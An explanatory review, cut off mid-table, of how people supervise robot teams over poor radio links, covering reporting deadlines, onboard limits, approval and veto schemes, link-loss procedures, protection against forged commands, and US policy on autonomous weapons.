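In a simulated cave, a team of six robots lost one at 110 seconds and another at 263 seconds. Teammates noticed the losses after 62 and 42 seconds. The second repair was not complete until 398 seconds, more than two minutes after the breakdown, but the remaining robots finished the map at 624 seconds. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that news from the working robots may arrive slightly after the deadline while the others are waiting. Even with a deadline, whatever a broken robot learned after its last meeting is lost unless somebody recovers the robot.

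### How far the robots can go

A robot that has to report in time can only go so far. For a supervisor who stays in one place, Tian and colleagues give this limit on the team's reach:

d_max ≤ (1 − 1/2^N) × T_h × v_max + N × d_com.

N is the number of robots, v_max their top speed and d_com their radio range. The last term, N × d_com, is the length of a chain of robots, each at the edge of the next one's range. The rest of the formula is the distance the robots can gain by moving between contacts.

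The researchers state the formula without proof, but a simple schedule shows where the halving comes from. Suppose six robots leave the supervisor together at 0.5 m/s with a deadline of 120 seconds. Their first observations are due at 120 seconds, so one robot must turn back after 60 seconds, 30 m out. It carries everything the group has seen so far, so the next report isn't due until 180 seconds. The other five can therefore continue for another 30 seconds, to 45 m, before one of them must turn back. The next turns back at 52.5 m. Each robot adds half as much distance as the one before, so no number of robots can get past 60 m in this way.

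Radio range adds a little more. The table uses the speed of 0.5 m/s and range of 3.5 m from the iHERO simulations.

| Robots | Chain in constant contact | Limit with 120 s deadline | Limit with 240 s deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 m | 33.5 m | 63.5 m |
| 2 | 7 m | 52 m | 97 m |
| 4 | 14 m | 70.3 m | 126.5 m |
| 6 | 21 m | 80.1 m | 139.1 m |
| 12 | 42 m | 102 m | 162 m |

Six robots with a two-minute deadline can reach almost four times as far as six in constant contact. From there, doubling the deadline adds 59 m of reach, while doubling the team to twelve adds 22 m, nearly all of it from radio range. Because extra robots add so little, a supervisor who wants to cover a larger area without getting older information has to move closer.

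### What a shorter deadline costs in coverage

Tian and colleagues measured this trade-off by simulating six robots in a 50 by 30 m office with three long, separate corridors. The supervisor stayed in one corner. The robots mapped the whole office with a reporting deadline of 240 seconds, but only 53% of it with a deadline of 120 seconds. They met both deadlines. The supervisor's information was at most 227 seconds old with the longer deadline and 118 seconds old with the shorter one.

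The table gives the time of each return visit and how much of the office it added to the supervisor's map.

| Visit | 120 s deadline | 240 s deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 s: 15% | 232 s: 45% |
| 2 | 173 s: 19% | 432 s: 15% |
| 3 | 207 s: 0% | 588 s: 15% |
| 4 | 275 s: 6% | 762 s: 18% |
| 5 | 361 s: 2% | – |
| 6 | 431 s: 4% | – |

The visits account for all but 7% of the coverage in each run, and the robots could presumably see that 7% from the start. The supervisor with the shorter deadline was ahead at first, with about 41% of the map after 173 seconds, when the supervisor with the longer deadline was still waiting for a first visit. That visit brought the longer-deadline total to about 52%, nearly as much as the shorter-deadline team ever achieved.

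With the short deadline, the last four visits together added only 12%. By then the robots were spending most of their time travelling and meeting. The reach formula does not fully explain the shortfall. Its 80 m limit exceeds the office's 58 m diagonal, although the corridors make real routes longer. The formula gives the distance one robot might reach under ideal conditions, but a team runs out of useful exploring time well before it gets that far.

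A supervisor can change the deadline during a run. In another run, the supervisor shortened it from 160 to 120 seconds early on and then, at 330 seconds, extended it to 250. Exploration soon sped up, and the robots completed the map at 860 seconds. A short deadline makes sense while the robots are near the entrance and can return quickly, and a longer one as they get farther away. The new deadline reaches the robots only through return visits and meetings, so a supervisor who shortens it in an emergency cannot expect an immediate response.

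There are also simpler ways to meet a deadline than planned meetings. The researchers compared several, using four robots, a 150-second deadline and three runs per method in each place. The table shows the share of the area covered, with the average number of return visits in brackets.

| Method | Cave | Small office | Large office |
|---|---|---|---|
| iHERO, supervisor moves | 100% (4.3) | 100% (3.7) | 100% (5.3) |
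| iHERO, supervisor stays put | 91.5% (4.7) | 77.3% (5.3) | 69.5% (5.7) |
| Ring, but the same robot always returns | 86.4% (6.0) | 71.1% (11.7) | 65.7% (6.3) |
| Ring, no replanning between meetings | 74.8% (5.7) | 74.9% (5.7) | 62.5% (6.3) |
| Separate subgroups | 74.7% (10.7) | 84.7% (10.7) | 62.3% (13.7) |
| Each robot reports for itself | 67.9% (16.0) | 70.6% (16.0) | 63.6% (16.0) |

When the supervisor stayed in one place, the ring covered much more of the cave than robots that reported individually, but only six or seven percentage points more of each office. Its clearer advantage was that it reduced the number of visits by about two-thirds, which means less work for the supervisor, and each visit accounts for the whole team. The subgroups covered more of the small office than the ring did, although Tian and colleagues write that the ring had the highest coverage of the methods with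 a static supervisor.

### Moving the supervisor

The largest gains in the two offices came from letting the supervisor walk into the area the robots had already explored. But the robots plan their meetings around the supervisor's old position, so an unexpected move could make them late. Tian and colleagues therefore allow a move only if every planned meeting place is at least as quick to reach from the new position as from the old one. If the supervisor wants to go farther, the software suggests stops along the way. The software sends news of each move to the returning robot, which passes it on to the others.

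In a cave with five robots and a deadline of 100 seconds, a supervisor who did not move received 59% of the map. Two people who each moved three times received all of it, after 512 and 481 seconds. Choosing the moves at random within the permitted area also produced a complete map, after 490 seconds, but took six moves.

Random movement worked because the rule never lets the supervisor move farther from the planned meetings, which are usually near the frontiers. The benefit in this test therefore came mainly from the rule, not human judgment. Software could choose the stops about as well, at least when the only aim is to complete the map.

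A supervisor who moves may have to enter a cave or damaged building before knowing it is safe, which is the risk that sending robots is meant to avoid. The robots' map shows where the walls are, but it may not show gas or a weak roof. Where nobody can go in, the fair comparison is the row for a supervisor who stays put, where the deadline reduces the area covered by between 8% and 30%. A vehicle carrying a radio and a computer could perhaps replace the supervisor as the collection point, but it would need its own link to the supervisor.

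### Live help while other robots explore

A two-minute-old map is good enough for choosing where to search next, but not for driving a robot through a narrow gap. *FlyKites* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combines periodic reports with temporary live links. Its reporting rule is weaker than iHERO's because it only requires at least one robot, the messenger, to return to the supervisor in every interval of T_h. The messenger delivers the latest data it has, but its data on robots elsewhere in the ring can be arbitrarily old.

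When a robot needs help, a messenger carries the request to the supervisor. Software then finds the shortest route between the robot and the supervisor and chooses relay positions along it, spaced as far apart as radio range allows. It assigns robots to these positions so that the last one arrives as early as possible. The remaining robots close the gaps left in the ring and continue exploring.

Such a chain uses up robots quickly. Radios in the simulations had a range of 5 m, so a live link to a robot 30 m away along a straight passage needs five relays. In a team of eight, that leaves only two robots to explore. The supervisor can free some relays by walking towards the robot in trouble. In a simulated shopping centre, this saved two relays on one task and five on another.

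Eight robots explored a cave with a reporting interval of 60 seconds and found five places where they needed help. On average, they finished the task with help 303.6 seconds after finding the problem. When the team explored the whole cave before dealing with any requests, the average was 894 seconds. The whole mission took 1,571 seconds when the team helped at once and 1,647 seconds when it waited.

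In the other comparisons, a supervisor who walked to each robot instead of using a chain of relays needed 3,105 seconds. A supervisor who never moved could complete only three of the five tasks, because there were too few robots to reach the other two. The team spent much of the time rearranging itself, taking about 131 seconds per task to form a chain and return to the ring. Relays could save some of this time by going straight from one task to the next. When the software did not allow that, the mission took 2,792 seconds.

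### Several supervisors

MoRoCo restores the strict deadline and adds live links. Its seven kinds of request include the deadlines, live links and calls for help described earlier. A supervisor can also mark regions to explore first, move to another place, or require contact with another supervisor's team at least once every T_c seconds.

The robots in a live link leave the ring, so Tian and colleagues had to ensure the others could still meet the deadline. A robot that is about to leave first keeps its next appointment, where it tells its successor whom to meet from then on. To return, it waits beside the supervisor until a teammate arrives and lets it back into the ring. A supervisor who wants to move to a distant place has to wait until the live link is no longer in use, because robots outside the ring might not learn where the supervisor has gone.

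Splitting a large team between supervisors can save a lot of time. In a simulated underground site of 120 by 90 m, eight robots with one supervisor took 2,648 seconds to complete the map. Split into two teams, each with its own supervisor, they took 1,872 seconds. Most of this saving depended on planned exchanges between the teams. Without them, the mission took 2,433 seconds, and the area explored by both teams rose from 26.6% of the site to 84%.

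More frequent contact between teams sometimes led them to duplicate more work. In a smaller building, two teams of two robots shared their maps at least every 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and the area explored by both teams was 71.9%, 40.7% and 44.5% of the total, respectively. Teams that met too early had not finished exploring the areas near them, and after merging their maps they headed for the same places. Teams that met late did not know what the other had already covered. The trade-off differs from the one in the iHERO office because a shorter interval here reduced the quality of the cooperation as well as the time for exploring.

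MoRoCo's comparison with other exploration methods confirms how much the supervisor's position matters under a deadline. The researchers added return visits to three existing methods so that news would arrive within 160 seconds, and ran each five times with four robots. These methods covered 47% to 51% of a 60 by 50 m building, and new map data largely stopped arriving after about 400 seconds. MoRoCo covered 76% without the supervisor's help and 100% with it. At the 120 by 90 m site, the other methods covered about 20%, while MoRoCo covered 33% without the supervisor's help and 100% with it, though full coverage took 47 minutes.

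The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which were not designed to meet a deadline, but that is no reason to doubt MoRoCo's own 33%. On a large site, a strict deadline is incompatible with keeping the supervisor at the entrance.

### Conditions for meeting the deadline

All of this work assumes that robots can combine their maps reliably. If two robots disagree about where they are, the merged map may contain a passage that does not exist, and a robot may plan a meeting on the far side of a wall. Tian and colleagues point out that maps are easier to align when they overlap, but overlap means that two robots have spent time on the same ground. In their real-world test, both teams began in the same corner with a shared coordinate system, which avoided the hardest part of the problem.

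The deadline check also counts travel time but not the time to send data. This is reasonable when robots exchange small maps at close range over a fast radio. But on a 1 Mbit/s link, a 10-megabyte laser scan takes 80 seconds to send, which is two-thirds of a 120-second deadline. Robots on such a link would have to send smaller maps or include the sending time in their plans.

Simulated radios were also simpler than real ones. In iHERO and FlyKites, two robots could communicate whenever they were within a fixed distance and had a clear line of sight. In MoRoCo's more detailed model, signal quality varied and the robots had to learn to predict it.

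The tests with real robots were small. iHERO ran on four robots moving at 0.3 m/s through a 25 by 20 m office, with a robotics expert as the supervisor. The supervisor's information was never more than 102 seconds old, within the 120-second deadline, and the team completed the map in 484 seconds. In this small space, the team covered 85% even when each robot reported for itself, so the choice of method made less difference than in the simulations. FlyKites ran on three robots, which formed a chain so that the supervisor could inspect a room and push open a door.

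MoRoCo's test came closest to a real mission. Two supervisors, each with two robots, explored a 100 by 30 m office floor in about 42 minutes. The oldest news was 287 seconds old for one team and 263 seconds old for the other, within the 300-second deadline. Each supervisor also drove a robot over a live link, one to open a door and the other to pick up a bottle. But with only two robots per supervisor, the test gives little evidence of how many one person could handle. Even in the main simulated missions, most teams under one supervisor had four robots, and the largest had eight.

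One group at Peking University designed all of these systems and ran the comparisons. Tests by other groups in mines or collapsed buildings would be more convincing, particularly if robots broke down or the radio failed in unexpected ways.

### Reporting when the news matters

A fixed deadline does not depend on how urgent a robot's news is. The robot returns on time even if it has found only another empty room, as happened in the iHERO office when one returned at 207 seconds. *BodyGuards* (Tian, Bao and Guo, 2026) replaced the deadline with an estimate of how useful the news would be.

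In one task, a person has to walk to a target through an unknown building or cave where hidden adversaries make some areas dangerous. Robots go ahead to find a safe route. The person does not know when a robot will return, so the robot has to plan a meeting somewhere on the person's expected path. For various points on that path, it estimates how soon the person could reach the target after hearing its latest findings there, and it chooses the meeting point that gives the earliest arrival.

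In one simulated run, the robots found that adversaries were blocking the shortest route. When their report reached the person after 132 seconds, the estimated remaining distance rose from 30 to 60 m, and the person turned around. A later report would have meant a longer walk back.

The researchers compared this with robots that returned at fixed intervals. The table shows how long the person took to reach the target, averaged over five runs.

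| Setting | Returns timed by usefulness | Returns at fixed intervals | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one robot | 528 s | 580 s | 10% |
| Office, two robots | 682 s | 873 s | 28% |
| Cave, one robot | 731 s | 835 s | 14% |
| Cave, two robots | 1,094 s | 1,225 s | 12% |

Returning only when the person had reached the end of the known safe route was also slower, by 12% to 24%. Missions took less than 650 seconds at every radio range from 1 to 200 m, although the number of return visits fell from 12 to none as the range grew. In a test with two real robots, one discovered three dangerous areas and told the person 22 seconds later.

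But BodyGuards can estimate how useful a piece of information will be only because it has a single, well-defined aim, to get one person to one place. A supervisor searching for survivors may not know in advance which detail will matter. Without a deadline, the supervisor also can't tell whether a silent robot is in trouble or has nothing useful to report.

Other recent methods also try to avoid long trips to make contact. When Achey and colleagues required a full meeting for every transmission, the robots' paths were up to 2.4 times as long as under their own method. *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (2026) describes a compromise called MACE, in which robots have regular times for making contact. Each robot first estimates how much exploration it would lose by attempting contact, and makes the attempt only if the loss is small. These robots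 exchange information more often than robots that rely on chance meetings. However, a robot far from its teammates may repeatedly skip its appointments, and a supervisor often most needs to hear from the distant robot.

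## Limiting what robots may do without permission

A reporting deadline limits only how long a robot can stay silent. Supervisors can also restrict what the robot does between reports by setting limits before it leaves. A robot might have to stay inside a marked area, turn back at a certain battery level, or wait for a person's approval before it opens a door.

The best argument for such limits is that most of them work without a link. Once a limit is stored on the robot, it uses no bandwidth, and jamming cannot stop the robot from reading it. The same limit can apply to three robots or three hundred without adding to the supervisor's work. The robot's computer can also check an action against it in a fraction of a second, while asking the supervisor over the delayed link in the earlier example would take at least 6 seconds.

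Limits also help the supervisor interpret silence. A robot that walks at 0.7 m/s and has been silent for 26 minutes could be up to 1.1 km from where it last reported. If it has to stay within 200 m of the entrance, rescuers have a much smaller area to search. The supervisor can also be fairly sure that the robot has not disturbed anything farther away.

### Kinds of limit

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from standards and research. It distinguishes between permissions that people give during a mission, safe responses to failure, and override powers built into the design. On a poor link, the most important difference between limits is whether they need a person at the moment they apply, and approval is the only limit in the table that does.

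| Limit | Example | What enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Stay out of the north tunnel | Software that compares the robot's position with a stored boundary | The position is wrong, or nobody marked the danger |
| Time or energy | Turn back after 8 minutes | The robot's clock or battery monitor | Conditions change, and the return takes longer than planned |
| Task rule | Search a room before removing anything | Planning software or a separate monitor | Somebody wrote the rule badly, or the robot misjudges whether a step is complete |
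| Approval | Ask before opening a door | The supervisor, with software that blocks the action until an answer arrives | No answer comes, or the supervisor answers in a hurry |
| Link-loss procedure | Return after two minutes without contact | A timer on the robot | The procedure is dangerous in that place, or an enemy triggers it |

An area limit can list the places a robot must avoid or the only places it may enter. With a list of forbidden places, the robot can still drive into a danger that nobody marked. A list of permitted places prevents this, but nobody can write a complete one in advance for an unexplored cave. The supervisor has to extend the list as maps arrive, which requires the communication link.

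A moving robot also needs a margin to stop before it reaches a boundary. A drone flying at 10 m/s that slows by 2 m/s every second needs 25 m to stop. If its software takes half a second to react and its position estimate may be off by 5 m, as with the OFFSET drones, it has to start reacting 35 m before the boundary.

Wind alone can make a time limit fail. Suppose a drone flies at 10 m/s through the air and has 20 minutes of battery, including 4 minutes in reserve. In still air, it can fly out for 8 minutes and return without touching the reserve. With a 3 m/s wind behind it, it covers 6.2 km in those 8 minutes but returns at only 7 m/s, and its battery, including the reserve, runs out 1.2 km from home. Under an energy rule, the drone would keep recalculating the energy needed to return and would turn round after 5.6 minutes.

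A limit is more dependable if the software that checks it is separate from the software that chooses the robot's actions. Otherwise one fault can cause both a dangerous action and a failure to stop it. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe their company's version of this separation. Trained models propose actions, and a rules engine compares every consequential action with fixed limits before it happens. The engine refuses any action that breaks a limit, however useful it might otherwise be.

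One design extends the older Simplex architecture, in which a capable but unproven controller normally runs the machine and a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over near the edge of the safe range. On a drone, the simpler controller might only need to brake before a boundary. But the second controller does not help if both use the same wrong position.

### Writing a task rule and checking it on board

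Some limits concern the order of events. Engineers can write these in temporal logic, which adds words such as "eventually", "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HECTOR*, use it to direct large simulated fleets. They give this form for the missions in their tests:

◇(delivery ∧ ◇surveillance) ∧ (¬capture U surveillance)

The symbol ◇ means "eventually", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The first half requires a delivery at some point and surveillance at the same time or later. The second half forbids the capture of moving targets until surveillance has taken place.

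Software can turn a rule like this into an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. The second half of the rule needs only two states. The robot starts in the state "not surveyed", which has no permitted move for capture. Completing the surveillance moves it to "surveyed", where capture is allowed. An onboard monitor checks an action by looking up the current state, and blocks the action if that state has no permitted move for it. This check takes very little computing and no messages.

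However, the robot must know that the surveillance is complete before it may begin the capture. If a teammate did the surveillance, the robot has to wait until that news reaches it. A rule that covers several robots therefore depends on the links between them, even if each robot has its own copy of the rule.

A rule can also permit more than its author meant. If the fleet can do surveillance twice, the formula above allows the order surveillance, capture, delivery, surveillance, even though somebody might read it as requiring delivery, then surveillance, then capture. A monitor would let the four-step order pass because it checks only the formula.

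HECTOR checks these rules during planning, not with a monitor on each robot. The operator enters a mission by voice, text or template, and the software converts it into temporal logic. A planner then builds the teams' task lists step by step, adding a task only if the automaton has a permitted move for it. It plans six tasks at a time and replans when the teams have finished more than half of them, when the operator changes something, or when a team reports that it cannot continue. The robots in each team divide up the detailed work among themselves.

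The operator can ask to add a mission, cancel one, change its deadline or priority, or move particular robots to it. In the main simulation, an operator used all four kinds of request while 80 robots worked in an area of 260 by 42 m. The fleet completed 32 tasks, made up of 482 smaller ones, in 180.4 seconds. The software replanned 12 times, taking 0.36 seconds on average and at most 0.87 seconds.

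At one point the operator raised the priority of one task but also requested that ten robots needed for that task work on another. The software detected the conflict and prompted the operator to choose between the two requests. This kind of check is useful on a slow link because the operator learns of a mistake before the robots act on it.

Wang and colleagues compared HECTOR with eight alternatives on 30 tasks. The table shows four of them.

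| Method | Total response time | Average response per mission | Longest planning time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HECTOR | 184.4 s | 34.6 s | 0.76 s | 100% |
| All known tasks planned at once | 182.1 s | 77.1 s | 415.8 s | 100% |
| One task per team at a time | 325.7 s | 115.6 s | 0.56 s | 100% |
| Single optimisation, no teams | 327.8 s | 99.1 s | 144.0 s | 100% |
| Network-flow method | 183.5 s | 41.8 s | 5.98 s | 96% |

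Planning everything at once gave a slightly shorter total time, but one round of planning took longer than the simulated mission. HECTOR also worked with larger fleets. With 170 robots, 100 tasks and a 10% failure rate, it completed every task, and no round of planning took more than 1.65 seconds.

These results show that software can quickly apply ordering rules to a large fleet. They are weak evidence about robots that lose contact, because a team's robots need a connected network to coordinate, and Wang and colleagues are still working on realistic models of intermittent communication. The software also generally lets a task finish once it has started. When the operator moved one surveillance task up the queue 15 seconds into the mission, the team already working on another task continued with it. A supervisor would need a separate command to stop a dangerous action immediately.

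### The cost of waiting for approval

If a robot makes m decisions that need approval and waits R seconds for each answer, it loses

m × R seconds

when it has to stand still while waiting. The wait includes the delay in both directions, the time the request spends in the supervisor's queue, and the time the supervisor takes to decide.

| Wait for each answer | 3 decisions | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
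| 10 s | 30 s | 3 min 20 s |
| 60 s | 3 min | 20 min |
| 240 s | 12 min | 80 min |

Robots that report through meetings could plausibly wait four minutes for permission to act. Under a 120-second reporting deadline, a confirmation request like those in MoRoCo could take two minutes to reach the supervisor, and the answer might take another two to return. Twenty such requests would take 80 minutes, which is longer than a one-hour mission. If only three of the decisions are irreversible, the supervisor can require approval for those alone and reduce the waiting time to 12 minutes.

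A robot loses less time waiting for permission if it has other useful work to do. If each wait lasts 60 seconds and the robot can work for 45 of them, it loses 15 seconds per decision. This helps a robot that can map the next room while it waits, but not one that is holding up a piece of rubble.

Approval also uses the supervisor's time. If each robot makes 20 requests an hour and each takes the supervisor 10 seconds, a team of 18 robots takes up the whole hour. With more robots, the queue keeps growing, so R rises for every robot. The supervisor may then start approving requests without checking them properly, which removes most of the protection even though most of the delay remains.

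### What silence means

Supervisors can reduce the time robots spend waiting for permission by approving a class of actions in advance, such as opening any unlocked door on the ground floor. They can also let robots announce an action and proceed unless somebody vetoes it. The table assumes 20 decisions, a 30-second wait for an answer, and a veto period just long enough for an objection to arrive.

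| Scheme | Time spent waiting | Meaning of silence when the link is down |
|---|---|---|
| Approval case by case | 10 min | No |
| Approval of a class in advance | None | The earlier permission still applies |
| Proceed unless vetoed | 10 min | Yes |

A robot that needs approval for every action stops when no approval arrives. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes drones using Ukraine's Pasika system that fly to a set area and circle there until ordered to strike targets the operator has identified. If the order cannot get through, the drones do not strike, but they use up their batteries while they wait.

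Approving a class of actions in advance avoids waiting for permission each time, but the supervisor cannot withdraw that approval from a robot that is out of contact. An expiry time limits how long an unwanted approval lasts. If approval expires 20 minutes after the last contact, it will end within that time even if no further message gets through. Each renewal takes one short message. Shorter approvals give the supervisor more control but stop the robot sooner when the link fails.

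A veto scheme, in which the robot acts unless the supervisor objects, saves less time than it seems to. If an objection takes 30 seconds to arrive and the robot waits only 5 seconds, the supervisor cannot object in time to prevent the action. If the robot waits the full 30 seconds, it loses as much time as it would waiting for approval. The advantages are that a busy supervisor does not have to answer every message and that the wait has a fixed maximum.

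A plain veto scheme is also weakest when the link fails, because the robot may then do everything it has announced. Designers can prevent this by making the robot treat an announced action as forbidden unless the supervisor's console confirms that the announcement arrived. This confirmation doesn't show that the supervisor has read the announcement.

### Stop, return, continue or land

A link-loss procedure specifies what a robot does when it loses contact with its supervisors. Stopping suits a ground robot in a quiet building, but the robot may block a doorway that its teammates need. A drone that stops and hovers keeps draining its battery. Returning works if the way back is open and the robot has enough energy. Continuing keeps the mission going, but supervisors can't correct mistakes. A drone can also land, but it may come down on a road, in water or among people.

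The robot also has to decide how long to wait before treating the link as lost. With a 10-second timer, a drone that flies behind a building for 20 seconds would start its return unnecessarily. With a 10-minute timer, a drone with 15 minutes of battery might not have enough left to get home. Designers can combine the procedures to avoid both problems. A drone could hover for 30 seconds, then return, and land early only if its battery could not last the journey.

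Limits can also conflict with each other when a robot is out of contact. One requirement that Mavridou and colleagues describe is that a human should authorise a restart after a failure. This is sensible when a person is beside a factory robot, but in a cave it could strand a robot that would otherwise recover. CERBERUS's ANYmal 1 was similarly stuck because only the supervisor could cancel its recovery routine.

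US aviation rules for small civilian drones, known as Part 107, let the pilot choose what a drone does if control is lost, but the pilot must make sure that losing control for any reason poses no undue hazard to people, property or other aircraft. For example, the drone might land at once if it is over open farmland but fly back to a cleared site if it is over a town.

Part 107 also bars one person from piloting more than one drone at a time, though the Federal Aviation Administration can waive this rule. Operators of drone light shows use such waivers to fly hundreds of aircraft with one pilot. In August 2025 the agency proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, which would let one person oversee several highly automated drones. The number of drones a civilian pilot can supervise therefore depends on the law as well as on the pilot's attention and the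 link's bandwidth.

### Jamming and forged commands

Civilian link-loss procedures are designed for accidental loss of contact. In war, an enemy can cause the loss and choose where it happens. Flying straight home after losing contact is safe for a delivery drone, but it may lead the enemy to a military drone's operators. A drone that lands instead may give the enemy a working machine to study or reuse. The Ukrainian unit that switched its jammer on and off exploited the drones' predictable response to losing contact.

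A military designer therefore has reason to let a robot continue, vary its route home, or go to a meeting point away from its operators. Each option makes the robot harder for its own side to find as well. The robot's mistakes also last longer, and an armed robot's mistakes may kill people.

An enemy might also send false commands. To guard against this, the supervisor's console can attach to each command a code calculated from the command and a secret key. The robot repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the codes differ. Each command also needs a number that the robot will accept only once. Otherwise an enemy could record a genuine command to return and play it back the next day.

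This protection takes up bandwidth. On the slow acoustic link described earlier, which carries 30 bytes every 4 seconds, a 16-byte code would fill more than half of a message. If every robot in a swarm holds the same key, an enemy who captures one robot may be able to command the rest. Digital signatures avoid this risk, because robots can check a signature without holding the secret needed to make one. But a common type of signature takes 64 bytes, so even a 10-byte order would need three messages and 12 seconds.

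How carefully a robot should check a stop command depends on the harm a false stop could do. In a warehouse, a false stop delays work by a few minutes, so designers can make stopping easy and accept occasional false stops. On a battlefield, a false stop could leave a robot in front of the enemy, so the robot has to check the order more carefully. But if part of a genuine stop order is lost in transmission, the check can fail and the robot will not stop.

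Checking commands does not protect a robot against false satellite signals. If false signals shift its apparent position by 500 m, the robot may leave its permitted area while its software shows it inside. The robot can compare its satellite position with estimates from its cameras or wheel counts and treat a large disagreement like a lost link. It then needs a safe procedure that does not depend on knowing exactly where it is.

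### US rules on autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets US policy on armed robots. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

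A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A commander who tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain model is therefore approving a class of targets in advance, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon. The same drone is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out the tanks.

The department allows autonomous weapons, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive does not define. Three senior officials must approve most of these weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. The exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against incoming objects. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

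The directive requires a weapon to end an attack or get more input from an operator if it cannot complete the attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. Without a link, the weapon can only end the attack. The directive sets no maximum time or area.

The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense policy required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to be designed so that they would not choose new targets if communications failed. The 2023 version omits that clause. However, a weapon that began choosing its own targets when the link failed would have an autonomous mode, so it would need the senior reviews unless one of the exceptions applied. The department can now approve such a design, but a developer cannot avoid review by calling it semi-autonomous.

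These rules are under revision. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the 2023 text appears to be the latest published version. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

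Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would keep foreign adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. In his letter, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that the United States could lose access to bases in allied countries after such an incident. An enemy might therefore gain more by making a weapon hit the wrong target than by disabling it.

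Written limits also need people to apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including weapons. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, although the Pentagon's guidelines encourage this. Some projects were still at an early stage, and the ten were a small share of the more than 300 under way. The office that helps teach staff the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

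### Weapons that continue after losing contact

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that US policy requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in each decision to attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* makes the same point about the 2012 directive. On this view, commanders can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the kind of target, the area, the time and the weapon, and they remain responsible for those choices even if nobody can contact the weapon afterwards.

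Supporters of prior authorisation can point to homing missiles, which already finish an attack without further orders. If every armed drone had to wait for permission, an enemy could stop it from attacking by jamming the link. A person who approves each target over a poor link may also have only one blurred or outdated picture to go on, so the approval may add delay but little judgment.

Those who want a human decision on each target reply that circumstances change after launch. Civilians may enter the area, or soldiers may surrender, and a commander who approved the attack an hour earlier cannot take this into account. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive and pointed out that it lists jamming, false signals and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. These are the conditions in which a weapon would act alone. The Congressional Research Service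 notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want international regulation or a ban on ethical grounds.

US military thinking may be moving towards a veto scheme. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the US military foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" in targeting principles approved in April 2026. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. A human monitor can veto an action only while there is a link. If the weapon may continue without one, a human again has to make the judgment before launch.

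The reliability of that earlier judgment depends largely on how long it has to last. Suppose civilian vehicles enter a target area at random, once every 30 minutes on average. The chance that at least one arrives is about 15% during a five-minute attack but 98% over two hours. Prior authorisation is therefore much easier to defend for a missile that lands within minutes than for a drone that searches a wide area for hours. Requiring the supervisor to decide on each target would protect civilians who arrive late in both cases, as long as the supervisor can see them. However, the drone would have to hold fire whenever the link was down.

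## How much information a supervisor needs

Designers disagree about how much a supervisor needs to know about the robots before approving an action, changing an order or sending help. Some believe that a summary of the group is enough and that extra data overloads people. Others believe that a supervisor with only a summary will miss faults, because faults show only in the details of individual robots.

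Petersen and von Stryk, in *Towards a General Communication Concept for Human Supervision of Autonomous Robot Teams*, argue that a person who gives high-level orders needs to know each robot's health, its current and next tasks, and how the mission is going. They think this person does not need live video or a robot's exact distance from an obstacle, and that a robot should send a map or picture only when a particular decision requires one.

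Some evidence suggests that too much information can overload supervisors. In *FleetScape* (2026), drone pilots' average workload ratings rose from 4.17 to 5.83 and then 6.33 as their fleets grew, and the pilots felt less aware of the situation. But bigger fleets also gave them more to do, so the extra information may not have been the only cause. Tests of what the pilots actually knew about the mission's progress gave mixed results.

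One argument for giving supervisors detailed information is that they can become complacent without it. Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, cite research in which people became less likely to notice a failure when the automation had been working steadily. A summary that looks normal for an hour could have the same effect. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lists both details and summaries among the things an operator needs to know during a swarm search, such as the positions of individual robots and the number near the target.

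### Thirty robots at three levels of bandwidth

In *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations* (2012), Nunnally, Walker and colleagues studied this question with 25 participants, who each directed 30 simulated robots for ten minutes at each of three bandwidths. Participants had to find six coloured targets in an open area and identify which of six regions each was in. They could tell the swarm to head towards a point or to stop. The robots agreed on a direction by averaging their headings, as in the delay experiment by Walker and colleagues.

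| Bandwidth | What reached the supervisor | What the screen showed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | One robot's state at a time, with the turn passing to a random neighbour | The last 21 updates, some of them from the same robot |
| Medium | Summaries from up to four robots every half second | Each group's centre, spread and agreement on direction, and the share of its robots detecting a target |
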